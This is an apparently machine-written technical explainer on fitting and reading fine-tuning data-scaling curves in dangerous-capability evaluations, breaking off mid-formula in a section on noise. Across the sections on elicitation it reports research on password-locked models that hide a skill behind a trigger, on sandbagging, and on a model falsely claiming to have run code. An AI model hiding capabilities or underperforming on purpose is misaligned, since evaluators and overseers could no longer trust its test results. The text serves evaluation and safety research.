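# Fitting and comparing fine-tuning data-scaling curves in AI capability evaluations

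## What the curve measures and what evaluators conclude from it

A fine-tuning data-scaling curve plots an AI model's test score against the number of distinct examples in its fine-tuning set, with a separate training run for each point. Some researchers instead plot the loss, which measures how improbable the model makes the correct answers, so lower is better. Fine-tuning is a short second round of training that follows a language model's initial training on an enormous body of general text. It uses examples of one task, each a prompt with a good answer, and adjusts the model's weights to make answers of that kind more probable.

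Evaluators fine-tune a model to find out whether it could help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack, because prompts alone can understate its abilities. They also use the shape of the curve to judge whether the model had the skill before training. If the score jumps after a handful of examples and then barely moves, they usually conclude that training brought out a skill the model already had (an elicited skill). If the score keeps climbing as examples are added, they usually conclude that the model learned the skill from the examples (a taught skill). Both conclusions rest on a few points, and it is far from clear how much so few points can support.

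### Building the curve

The evaluator first sets aside a fixed set of test questions, then draws training subsets of increasing size from the remaining examples. The size usually doubles each time, for example from 4 to 8 to 16 and so on up to 512. The evaluator fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on each subset and tests every copy on the same questions. A run is one complete fine-tuning on one subset with one seed, followed by one test. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights, so a different seed gives a somewhat different score for the same subset. Eight sizes with three seeds each make 24 runs.

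Because the training sizes double, the horizontal axis is logarithmic, and steepness is naturally measured as the slope per doubling, which is the change in score, in percentage points, when the number of examples doubles. Going from 4 to 512 examples takes seven doublings, so a score that rises from 40% to 61% over that range gains three points per doubling on average, while one that rises from 60% to 61% gains about a seventh of a point. A plateau is a range of training sizes over which the slope per doubling stays below a margin that the evaluator stated in advance. The definition needs a margin because hardly any measured curve is exactly flat.

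Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of such curves across machine learning, give the exact definition. Let Sₙ be a random training set of n examples, A the training procedure, and R(A(Sₙ)) the expected loss of the resulting model on new data. The curve is the average of that loss over all the training sets one might have drawn:

R̄(n) = E[ R(A(Sₙ)) ]

*Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the same field, averages over seeds as well. Evaluators don't observe this average. Each run gives the score for one subset and one seed on a finite set of questions, and Viering and Loog warn that a single training set may deviate considerably from the expected behaviour. The few measured points are therefore scattered around the true curve, which is impractical to compute in full.

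### Steps, passes and distinct examples

"Learning curve" can also mean a plot of score against the number of training steps within one run, which Viering and Loog call a training curve. A training curve takes only one run, whereas a data-scaling curve takes many, but the score after the first 64 of 512 examples is an unreliable substitute for the score from a run on 64. Most training recipes change the learning rate (the size of each weight update) during the run, and a run stopped an eighth of the way through is still making large updates.

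Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, avoided the problem by starting every run from the original model, with its own learning-rate schedule. Their training sets ranged from 200 to 51,200 worked solutions, each contained in the next, and they tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Their results also bear on a second confusion, between distinct examples and repeated passes over the same examples. With the same number of weight updates, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200.

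The curve depends on what the experimenter holds constant as the training set grows. In one experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mathematics solutions written by a stronger model. When they fixed the number of passes through the data at 16, increasing the training set from 400 to 1,600 examples raised the average score from 26.1% to 35.5%, or 4.7 points per doubling. When they fixed the number of updates at 25,600, increasing the training set from 1,600 to 25,600 examples lowered the score from 35.5% to 13.3%. Both comparisons used the same model, data pool and test.

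Repeating examples does not always help. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found on four commercial tasks that held-out loss rose after about two passes, while an automated judge's ratings of the answers did not improve. Tripling the number of distinct examples, by contrast, lowered the loss in every experiment on three model sizes. These findings conflict less than they seem to with those of Kopiczko and colleagues, who also saw held-out loss rise while benchmark scores went up. Still, the two studies do not give evaluators a number of passes that is right for every task, and a curve is hard to interpret unless its author states how many passes were used for each point.

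### From shape to skill

The inference that evaluators draw has three premises.

1. If the model already has the skill, a few examples are enough to make it show, and further examples add little. The true curve rises early and then stays on a plateau.
2. If the model lacks the skill, it needs many examples, and each doubling keeps adding to the score. The true curve climbs steadily over the range tested.
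3. The measured points reveal which of these shapes the true curve has.

The evaluator then concludes that fine-tuning elicited the skill if the curve plateaus early, and taught it if the curve climbs steadily. According to the premises about the model, whether it already had the skill determines the shape of the curve. The evaluator is inferring in the opposite direction, and so must also assume that nothing else produces the same shapes.

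*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model to explain why latent skills need so little data. Suppose a model already contains several rules for answering, and the only uncertainty is which one the task calls for. Acceptable replies to "What is 2 + 2?", for example, include "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2", depending on the rule. A training example that fits only one rule identifies the right one, so later examples add almost no information.

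Donoway and colleagues treat learning an absent skill as the coupon collector's problem from probability theory. The skill consists of n separate pieces, and the training set has to contain each piece at least once before the model can generalise. If examples arrive at random, covering all the pieces takes n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) examples on average, which grows roughly as n log n. For 100 pieces, that is about 519 examples. The toy model supports "many examples" better than "a steady climb", because its gains speed up as coverage nears completion and tail off afterwards.

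Experiments also support this, though they measure bits of information rather than numbers of examples. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a single example is sometimes enough. Donoway and colleagues describe an intervention in which experimenters first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, in a different notation. The model then needed 10 to 100 times less information for the target task. Their measure, excess description length, adds up the model's loss on each training example just before learning from it, then subtracts the loss the finished model would incur on the same number of new examples. They developed it because, in their view, accuracy and loss curves do not cleanly separate elicited skills from taught ones, an objection that becomes important once the curve's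 shape is no longer in doubt.

Several groups have tried the same reasoning with something other than examples on the horizontal axis:

- *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* varies the number of weights that training may change. As few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.
- *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) counts passes. Medical identifiers of which the model already had strong traces settled in around passes 4 to 8, earlier than those with moderate traces.
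- Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, study behaviours where the other work studies skills, and train only a fraction of an adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that training changes while the original weights stay fixed. One open model was known to claim falsely that it had run code. With 5% of the adapter in training, that behaviour reached 64% of its level under full training, and two control behaviours reached 0%.

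Kane and colleagues found that the difference between models with and without the hidden behaviour disappeared when they trained too large a fraction of the weights. With enough training, a model that lacks the behaviour comes to match one that has it, so the difference is visible only at intermediate amounts of training. Something similar may well hold for numbers of examples, which is one reason to measure a whole curve rather than rely on a single budget.

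### Why the distinction matters for risk

If four examples are enough to unlock a dangerous skill, the skill is within reach of anyone who can fine-tune the model, whether through a company's fine-tuning service or by downloading the weights. If it takes thousands of expert-written examples, the barrier is higher and, as Donoway and colleagues add, more predictable. Two models that give equally poor answers before fine-tuning can therefore pose very different risks if one needs four examples to give good answers and the other needs thousands.

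Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats testers who fine-tune a model as stand-ins for the outsiders who might modify it. If the testers are at least as skilled and well staffed as those outsiders, their score is an upper bound on what the outsiders could get. The post separately discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests. Fine-tuning can train that away too, provided that the model also underperforms on the training tasks and that the training signal penalises the underperformance. The post also predicts more ordinary failures. For instance, human demonstrations may suit a model badly if it would do better with a strategy that no human would use.

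Evaluators have some reason for caution. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) points to numerous cases in which people drew new capabilities out of a model, sometimes long after its release.

### The password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the experimental design behind the inference in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They studied when fine-tuning brings out a skill that a model has but does not show. Because few natural cases are known, they created artificial ones.

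Greenblatt and colleagues trained each model to imitate a strong source, such as a well-trained model or the answer key, when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password was an innocuous sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both ends of the prompt. In 80% of the weak examples, a wrong password appeared in its place. The trained model performed well with the right password and badly without it. They then fine-tuned this locked model on good demonstrations without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back, using the score with the password as the ceiling.

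By their definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt makes the model show it, where a "reasonable" prompt doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Locked models have the skill in this sense by construction. This makes them very useful as test cases, because evaluators usually don't know before drawing the curve whether fine-tuning will elicit a skill or teach it, and here they do.

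The main experiments covered four tasks and tested on a fifth of each dataset, which was held out from both locking and unlocking. Each plotted point is an average over three seeds, shown with its standard error.

| Task | Locked model | Problems | Source of good demonstrations | What fine-tuning recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | 3,837 | GPT-4 | Close to the ceiling; 512 examples not much better than 4 |
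| Mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek-7B-Math | 12,500 | GPT-4 | Close to the ceiling; 512 examples not much better than 4 |
| Finding faults in code | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | 3,726 | Reference critiques by GPT-4 | Well below the ceiling; 512 examples not much better than 4 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | 15,439 | Correct answers | Close to the ceiling, but only after a few hundred examples |

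On the three tasks that require a long written answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and the score hardly changed over the seven doublings from 4 to 512 examples. This is the best direct evidence for the premise that latent skills need few examples. Runs on 4 examples made 64, 128 or 256 passes over the data and runs on 512 made 1, 2 or 4, so the total amount of training was of the same order. The similar scores therefore concern the number of distinct examples, which is what the premise is about. For each size, Greenblatt and colleagues kept the number of passes that scored best on the test itself, which probably inflates every score a little.

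Two other checks suggest that fine-tuning unlocked a capability the model already had. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the other areas, which is hard to explain if the examples were teaching the mathematics. When the demonstrations came from the weak model, correctness still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the early jump therefore does not depend on the quality of the examples, though the researchers estimate that this share is small.

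MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, does not fit the pattern. That model had the skill just as much as the others did, yet recovering most of it took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a bare multiple-choice answer carries less information than a written-out solution and is easier to memorise. An evaluator who had stopped at 64 examples would presumably have seen the score still rising and, by the reasoning above, concluded that fine-tuning was teaching the skill. How many examples count as "few" therefore depends on how much information each one contains.

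The height of a plateau also depends on the demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the good demonstrations with answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below what they could do with the password, no matter how many examples they received. The gap on code critiques seems to have a similar cause, since it nearly disappeared when the demonstrations came from the strong model whose answers had been used in the locking. So a curve can flatten at the most that one set of demonstrations can elicit, even when the model is capable of more. The researchers concluded that the result of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, is weaker evidence about what the model could do than it appears.

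Fine-tuning may easily remove a lock that fine-tuning added, while naturally hidden skills may lie deeper. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues used a toy task in which very small models (18 million parameters) apply a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. They locked half of the 32 functions, in some models by fine-tuning at the end of training and in others by including the lock throughout training. The models locked throughout training needed 2 to 4 times as much data to unlock to the same extent. That is one or two doublings, enough to shift a plateau to the right without removing it. Among the models locked by fine-tuning, more locking data also made the lock harder to undo. Hofstätter and colleagues later used a technique called circuit-breaking to build locks that were harder to remove. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning unlocked the models; prompting and direct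 manipulation of their internal activations both failed.

All of these models had the skill by construction, so the experiments test the premise about latent skills but not the premise about absent ones. A fine-tuning run on a generation task took about one hour on a single graphics processor, and the project included around 4,000 runs. An evaluator with a far larger model and a release deadline may be able to do only a dozen runs.

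An evaluator who has plotted a dozen runs still has three questions to answer before drawing a conclusion about the skill. Is the curve's shape real, or would other seeds, subsets or training settings have produced a different one? Does the shape continue past the largest training set tried? If it is real and does continue, what does it mean?

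## Power-law, log-linear and saturating curves

An evaluator can judge more precisely whether a curve has flattened, and whether it will stay flat, by fitting a formula to it. The formula gives the slope per doubling at any training size and the score that unlimited data would bring. Researchers use several families of formula, and their predictions differ most beyond the largest training size measured, which is often where the evaluator most needs an answer.

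### Five formulas

Here, D is the number of distinct training examples, S is the test score in per cent and L is the loss. For a test whose answers are marked right or wrong, the error rate, 100 − S, can stand in for L.

The log-linear curve is the simplest:

S = a + b × log₂ D

The parameter a is the score at one training example, where the logarithm is zero, and b is the change in score per doubling of the training data, which is the same at every training size. The score given by the formula grows without limit as the data increases.

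A pure power law is a formula for the loss:

L = A / D^β

A is the loss at one example, and the exponent β sets the speed of the fall. Each doubling multiplies the loss by 2^(−β), so it removes about 11% of the remaining loss if β is 1/6 and about 29% if β is 1/2. The limit is zero loss, or a perfect score. Real tasks rarely permit that, if only because some answer keys contain mistakes, and Viering and Loog consider a non-zero limit a necessity for any challenging real-world problem. The power law with offset has one:

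L = A / D^β + E

E is the loss that remains with unlimited data, and A is now the part of the loss at one example that more data can remove. Going from D to 2D examples lowers the loss by (1 − 2^(−β)) × A/D^β. Each doubling therefore lowers the loss by 2^(−β) times as much as the previous doubling did, so the gains shrink but never reach zero.

In an exponential approach to a ceiling, they come much closer to stopping:

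S = C − (C − S₀) × e^(−D/K)

S₀ is the score before fine-tuning, C is the ceiling, and K is the number of examples needed to shrink the remaining gap to 1/e (37%) of its size. A power law shrinks the removable loss by the same factor with every doubling of the examples, whereas the exponential shrinks the gap by the same factor with every additional K examples. Later doublings add many times K examples, so the gap soon becomes negligible.

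The logistic curve is S-shaped:

S = F + (C − F) / (1 + (D₀/D)^k)

F is the floor where the score starts, C is the ceiling, D₀ is the number of examples at which the score is halfway between them, and k is the steepness. This version is symmetrical when D is plotted on a logarithmic axis, while textbooks often give one that is symmetrical in D itself.

How these curves look depends heavily on the axes:

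| Family | Score against D, linear axes | Score against log D | Error against D, both axes logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | Steep, then ever gentler | Straight line | Bends downwards and plunges as the error nears zero |
| Pure power law | Steep, then ever gentler | Rises in slowly shrinking steps | Straight falling line |
| Power law with offset | Steep, then nearly flat | Rises in shrinking steps and levels off | Falling line that bends towards the horizontal |
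| Exponential | Steep, then flat | Slow start, steep middle, sudden levelling | Flat, a sharp drop, then flat (with a 100% ceiling, the drop continues) |
| Logistic | An S squeezed against the left edge if k exceeds 1 | Symmetrical S | Flat, falling, flat |

Linear axes are a poor choice for judging a plateau because even a log-linear curve seems to level off on them. Viering and Loog warn that a linear axis for D can hide small but real gains. Plotting the logarithm of the gap to the ceiling against D on a linear axis turns an exponential into a straight line, which allows a quick check by eye.

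The next table gives one invented example of each family, with parameters chosen so that all five curves start near 40% and reach about 70%. The last column applies the plateau definition with a margin of one point per doubling.

| Example | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | Limit | Plateau begins near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear: a = 20, b = 5 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 | None | Never |
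| Pure power law: A = 95.2, β = 1/6 | 40.0 | 46.5 | 52.4 | 57.6 | 62.2 | 66.3 | 70.0 | 100 | 1.3 million |
| Power law with offset: A = 140, β = 1/2, E = 25 | 40.0 | 50.3 | 57.5 | 62.6 | 66.3 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 75 | 1,700 |
| Exponential: S₀ = 35, C = 70, K = 100 | 40.2 | 44.6 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 67.3 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 70 | 350 |
| Logistic: F = 40, C = 70, D₀ = 128, k = 2 | 40.5 | 41.8 | 46.0 | 55.0 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 69.5 | 70 | 590 |

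Each curve gains an average of about five points per doubling, so the average slope over the whole range cannot distinguish them. The log-linear curve and the pure power law stay within 2.6 points of each other throughout the range, a difference that scatter between runs could easily hide, but at 65,536 examples, beyond that range, they are 15 points apart. The logistic curve has a plateau before its rise as well as after it. Below about 14 examples, a doubling adds less than a point.

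### Why a log-linear curve must end

If b is positive, the log-linear formula gives a score above 100% once D exceeds 2^((100 − a)/b). In the table's example that is 2^16, or 65,536 examples, and one more doubling would give 105%. The same problem arises for every measure with a maximum. Viering and Loog raise this objection against Sun and colleagues, who had reported that image-recognition performance on a large internal Google dataset grew with the logarithm of its size. The formula also has no value at zero examples, so it cannot include the model's score before fine-tuning.

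A log-linear fit with a positive slope eventually predicts scores above 100%, and the slope determines how soon this matters. A model at 61% that gains a seventh of a point per doubling of the fine-tuning data would need 273 more doublings to reach 100%, which is far more data than anyone could collect. At five points per doubling, a model at 70% would reach 100% after six doublings, so its curve must flatten before then.

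A log-linear curve often describes the data well over a short range. D^(−β) equals e^(−β ln D), which is close to 1 − β ln D when β ln D is small, so a power law with a small exponent is nearly log-linear over its first few doublings. An evaluator can fit a straight line in ln D to estimate the slope within the measured range without assuming that the line continues beyond it.

### Situations learned one at a time

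The form of the curve may depend more on the task than on the learner. Novikov (2026) argues this using a simple model in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Hutter (2021) had already derived the model's two main results in *Learning Curve Theory*, for a machine that memorises labels.

Suppose that a task consists of separate situations, and that situation k comes up with probability p_k in both training and testing. The learner masters a situation the first time it appears in the training set, never forgets it, and learns nothing from it about the others. The chance that D examples all miss situation k is (1 − p_k)^D, and the chance that a test question concerns it is p_k. Adding up over all situations gives the share of test questions that the learner has not yet mastered:

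x(D) = Σ p_k × (1 − p_k)^D

If there are K equally frequent situations, every p_k is 1/K and the sum becomes (1 − 1/K)^D, which is about e^(−D/K). With K = 100, the unlearned share is about 85% after 16 examples, 53% after 64, 8% after 256 and 0.6% after 512. This is the exponential curve in the table, with K as the number of situations. Donoway and colleagues' coupon-collector model of absent skills is similar, but its learner gets credit only once it has every piece.

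Many real collections are far from even. In a Zipf distribution, as with words in a text, a few items are very common and a long tail is rare: the frequency of the k-th most common item is proportional to 1/k^(1+s) for some positive s. The unlearned share then falls as a power law:

x(D) ∝ D^(−β), with β = s/(1 + s)

A rough argument gives the exponent. After D examples, the learner has probably met every situation with a frequency above 1/D, which is roughly the D^(1/(1+s)) most frequent ones. The total frequency of the situations beyond rank r is proportional to r^(−s), so substituting D^(1/(1+s)) for r gives an unlearned share proportional to D^(−s/(1+s)), and β is s/(1+s). If s is 1, β is 1/2 and halving the unlearned share takes four times as many examples. If s is 1/2, β is 1/3 and halving it takes eight times as many.

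Mixed cases lie in between. Hutter shows that a task with a few groups of situations, each with its own frequency, produces a fast exponential fall in error followed by slower ones, which may blur together. Such a curve could well level off once the learner has met the common situations, then move again as it meets the rare ones. Novikov adds forgetting. If all situations are equally common, and the learner has probability w of mastering a situation it meets and probability u of losing it again, the score approaches w/(w + u) instead of 100%. With w = 0.7 and u = 0.3, the ceiling is 70%, even though the learner can master every situation.

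Results for the nearest-neighbour rule, a much older learner that gives a new case the label of the most similar training case, support the idea that the problem shapes the curve. Viering and Loog recount that when two equally common classes lie far apart, the rule errs only if all n training cases belong to the wrong class, so its expected error is 2^(−n), an exponential. On a different problem with overlapping classes, the same rule's error approaches 1/3 with a remainder that shrinks roughly as 1/n², a power law with offset.

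Under the situation model, an early plateau can mislead evaluators. If a narrow skill consists of 20 equally common situations, all new to the model, then after 100 examples the unlearned share is e^(−5), less than 1%, and the curve is flat. An evaluator would normally conclude from the early plateau that fine-tuning had elicited an existing skill, when it had taught the whole skill. The assumption that absent skills produce a long, steady climb fits a task with a heavy tail of rare situations much better than a small, uniform one.

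Novikov concludes more generally that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects how often different situations occur and does not reveal the learner's internal structure. The same power law can arise from differences between learners, between situations, or between the directions in which a network's weights can move.

Hutter calls the model a toy and has no indication that its results carry over to other kinds of model. Novikov notes that it leaves out transfer, interference and generalisation. This is a serious gap for language models. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models often recovered most of a skill from a single demonstration, which a learner that masters one situation at a time could not do. The toy model is more plausible for facts and special cases that a fine-tuned model has to learn one at a time.

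### The slow start and the rectified law

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* that fine-tuning loss often falls slowly at first, then faster, and only then settles into a power law. They call the slow stretch the "pre-power phase". None of the power laws above has this slow start, because on logarithmic axes a pure power law falls at a constant rate from the first example, and an offset can only make it flatter.

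They fine-tuned 30 open models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters on three datasets: English–Chinese translation, paragraph summarisation and a broad mixture of instruction-following tasks. The training set size started at 200 examples and doubled at each step up to 1,638,400. They did three runs at each size, searched for good learning rates and batch sizes, and measured loss on held-out data.

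The older formula that they tested is a power law with offset inside an additional exponent α:

L = (B/D^β + E)^α

Lin and colleagues prove that, for any positive parameters, its slope on logarithmic axes can never become steeper as D grows. It therefore cannot describe a slow phase followed by a faster one. Their rectified law drops α and adds a constant to the denominator:

L = B / (Dₗ + D^β) + E

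E is again the loss with unlimited data, B scales the part of the loss that training can remove, and β controls how fast the loss later falls. The new constant Dₗ, the "pre-learned data size", represents the relevant data that the model has in effect already learned from before fine-tuning. While D^β is small compared with Dₗ, new examples hardly change the denominator, so the loss stays close to its starting value, B/Dₗ + E. Once D^β is much larger than Dₗ, Dₗ no longer matters and the formula becomes an ordinary power law with an offset.

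For example, suppose β is 1/2 and Dₗ is 100. Then 88% of the removable loss remains after 200 examples, 83% after 400, and 50% after 10,000, where D^β equals Dₗ. Doubling the data from around 10,000 examples removes about twice as much loss as doubling it from 200. The number of examples corresponding to Dₗ is Dₗ^(1/β), here 10,000, so Dₗ is not a number of examples, despite its name.

Both formulas have four parameters, and each fit used about fifteen points. The average root-mean-square error on the logarithmic scale was 0.007 for the rectified law and 0.036 for the older form. The number of parameters cannot explain this fivefold difference, so the slow phase is very probably a real feature of these data. Earlier studies of power laws had mostly missed it because they began at around 100,000 examples, after the phase had ended. It lasted longest on the instruction mixture, which Lin and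 colleagues regard as the hardest of the three tasks, and ended soonest on summarisation. Almost all the models had left the slow phase by the time their loss fell below 2.2, but Lin and colleagues have no explanation for this threshold.

A dangerous-capability evaluation that stops at 512 examples may lie entirely within this slow early phase, where the curve is nearly flat and the main improvement is still to come. The model's score before fine-tuning helps distinguish a slow start from an elicited skill, because elicitation should produce a jump before the flat part and a slow start does not. The comparison is limited because Lin and colleagues measured loss on models that are small and old by current standards, while evaluators mostly measure scores.

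The fitted Dₗ alone is a shaky basis for claims about how much of a skill the model already had, because it is one of four parameters fitted together. With the other parameters fixed, a larger Dₗ delays the steep phase, yet in the experiments the stronger models entered it earlier. Their values of B and β must have differed as well.

The rectified law is less new than its derivation suggests. Algebraically, it is a decreasing logistic curve in log D, with k = β and D₀ = Dₗ^(1/β). In another notation, it is the four-parameter formula that Viering and Loog list as MMF4, which Gu and colleagues had already fitted to much simpler learners. Lin and colleagues contributed evidence that fine-tuned language models need a curve of this kind, and an interpretation of the extra constant.

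Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LENSLLM*, kept the structure of the law and replaced its constant:

L = B / (F(Θ, t) + D^β) + E

Θ is the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how strongly a training step on one input would change the model's output on another, and t is the training time. Under this approximation, F is the squared error that would remain after training the original model for time t. The slow phase therefore depends on measurable properties of the model, although Zeng and colleagues still fit t to the data. Their errors in predicting the test loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.036 across 14 models and three datasets, compared with 0.087 to 0.15 for the rectified law. These figures are not comparable with the 0.007 that Lin and colleagues report, because that figure measures the fit on a logarithmic scale.

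The improvement helped less with choosing which model to fine-tune. The correlation between predicted and actual performance rose by only two to three percentage points, for instance from 83.5% to 85.8% on summarisation. The new term is also harder to interpret than the old one. It grows with the model's remaining error, but for a given B, a larger value lowers the predicted loss, so it can hardly represent what the model has already learned.

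### The dispute over which family fits

Viering and Loog's review concludes that no universal model of learning curves exists. The power law with offset has the most support. Gu and colleagues found that it extrapolated best, and Kolachina and colleagues preferred it for machine translation after comparing several formulas in 30 settings. Frey and Fisher found that a power law without an offset fitted best on 12 of 14 datasets.

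There is also substantial evidence for curves other than the power law. In a study of decision trees on 121 datasets, at least one candidate formula fitted well on 86. Of those 86, the exponential had the lowest error on 64 and the power law with offset on 13. The study compared the formulas only on the points used for fitting, so it does not show which would have best predicted new ones. Singh found that the logarithm did best, but left the power law with offset out of the comparison and noted that the fits concentrated on the early part of the curve. Experiments with small neural networks found exponential curves on two problems with yes-or-no inputs and power laws on two with continuous inputs. This is roughly what one would expect from the situation model, since a few yes-or-no inputs allow only a limited number of distinct cases.

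Studies of large neural networks mostly report power laws, some over several orders of magnitude of data. Viering and Loog consider the power law only a good candidate, because many of these studies judged the fit by eye or tested no alternative. Theory does not settle the question either. Bousquet and colleagues proved that, for problems the learner can in principle solve perfectly, the best possible learners have exponential curves, power-law curves or curves that converge arbitrarily slowly.

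Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers fit the curves. Some take logarithms and fit a straight line by least squares, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Others minimise the squared error on the original scale, which gives more weight to the points where the loss is high. The two methods can yield different parameters from the same runs. Viering and Loog advise trying several formulas and reporting the best one's parameters and how well it fits.

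Another part is a matter of words. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, report that performance after fine-tuning follows a power law, but their formula is for accuracy instead of loss:

P = a × D^(1/b)

P is the accuracy in per cent, a is the accuracy at one example, and b controls how slowly accuracy grows. The curves come from Llama and Mistral models fine-tuned on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning questions. Each curve had at most five training sizes, from 100 to 10,000 examples, not counting the model before fine-tuning.

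Under a power law in accuracy, unlike one in error, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so the gain in points grows as the model improves. For Llama-3-8B on school mathematics, Raghavendra and colleagues fitted a = 19.47 and b = 7.66. With these values, going from 100 to 200 examples adds 3.4 points, and going from 3,750 to 7,500 adds 5.4. Extended further, the curve passes 100% at about 278,000 examples. Like a log-linear curve, it must therefore flatten at some point, but it is rising faster when it does.

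A curve can fit this formula well and still rise slowly. On coding, the same model's curve has b = 23.43, which multiplies accuracy by only 1.03 per doubling, or about one point. An evaluator with a two-point margin would call that a plateau, but Raghavendra and colleagues describe it as power-law scaling, just as they do a curve that climbs several points per doubling. They tested no rival formula, and with so few data points a log-linear or gently saturating curve might well have fitted about as closely. Their data are better evidence that these models kept improving up to several thousand examples than that accuracy follows a power law.

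*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) found that a logistic curve fits the share of the performance gap that fine-tuning recovers, as a function of the number of trainable weights. This does not establish that the score is logistic in the number of examples, although an S-shaped curve is a natural candidate for either variable because the share is bounded between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 fits, which multiply the effect of data by that of a second factor such as model size, are a further variant.

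An evaluator has no good reason to pick one family in advance and treat the limit of its fitted curve as a fact about the model. The rectified law has the best direct evidence for the loss of fine-tuned language models, and a log-linear fit is a fair summary of the slope within the measured range. None of these studies establishes a standard form for test scores after fine-tuning on 4 to 512 examples.

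### Curves that fit none of the families

All of these formulas, with their usual parameters, assume that more data never makes the result worse. Most also assume diminishing returns, with each further example adding less than the one before. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested how often real curves violate these two assumptions. They built a database of learning curves for 24 main learning methods on 265 datasets, with eight training sizes per doubling and 25 repetitions of each measurement. Their main analysis covers a curated set of 72 datasets and leaves out two of the methods.

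They call a curve monotone if its error never rises with more data, and convex if it has diminishing returns on a linear axis. A rectified law with β no greater than 1 is convex in this sense, even though on logarithmic axes it starts with the slow phase that Lin and colleagues found. The logistic example in the table is not convex, because its gain per example increases between 16 and 128 examples.

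A measured curve is hardly ever perfectly monotone, since noise alone pushes some points above their neighbours. Yan and colleagues therefore use a test that works as follows:

1. Average the error over the 25 repetitions at each training size.
2. Look at every pair of sizes, not just neighbouring ones, and find the pair for which the larger training set has the greatest excess of error over the smaller.
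3. Compare the 25 results at one size with the 25 at the other in a one-sided paired t-test. The pairing works because both sizes use the same random splits of the data.
4. Correct for having picked the worst pair out of many. With N sizes there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so divide the usual 5% threshold by that number (the Bonferroni correction).

With eight sizes there are 28 pairs, so the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.0018. The convexity test is similar but uses three sizes at a time, checking whether the error at the middle size lies above the straight line between the outer two. It divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of triples, 56 for eight sizes.

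By this standard, 11.1% of the curves were significantly non-monotone, 10.3% were significantly non-convex, and 14.3% were one or both. Some had a peak, where the error rises and then falls again. In others, performance dipped and did not recover within the measured range, and a few improved abruptly after a long flat stretch. Yan and colleagues treat doubtful curves as well behaved, so their tests miss small violations, though each may wrongly flag up to 5% of well-behaved curves. Only 8.1% of the curves in their earlier database, which had two sizes per doubling, were irregular. Its wider spacing probably hid some irregularities, and evaluators usually space sizes even more widely, at one per doubling.

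A smooth formula fits non-monotone curves poorly. When Yan and colleagues fitted a four-parameter power law, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for non-monotone curves as for monotone ones. A fit to an irregular curve still produces a ceiling and an exponent, so the evaluator has to check how large the errors are before using either.

The 14% figure does not carry over to language models, because the data are tables of features, the learners are mostly classical methods with default settings, and a few of those learners account for most of the violations. Support vector machines with a sigmoid kernel broke a rule in 58.1% of cases, while decision trees did so in 1.5%. The learner most similar to a language model, a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network), broke a rule in 27.9% of cases. Putting its inputs on a common scale removed most of those violations, and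 some of its peaks came from an interaction between batch size and training set size.

Nobody has produced a comparable count for fine-tuned language models, but Kopiczko and colleagues found that these models' curves can fall when the number of weight updates is fixed. The formulas above cannot reproduce such a fall with any positive slope or exponent.

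## Noise from seeds, training subsets and test questions

The scores used to fit a scaling curve depend on the seed, the sample of training examples and the set of test questions. The resulting errors are often as large as the gain from doubling the training set. If the true curve rises by one point per doubling, an error of two points at each size can hide the rise completely or make it look twice as steep. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) reviewed 415 papers that mention such randomness, 254 of which only acknowledge the problem. It also reports that changing only the seed can completely reorder a ranking of models.

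### The three parts of the error

Suppose an evaluator draws k training subsets of the same size, fine-tunes on each with r different seeds, and tests all k × r models on the same m questions. The variance of the average score around the true curve is then approximately:

Var = σ_T²/k + σ_R²/(k × r) + σ_Q²/m

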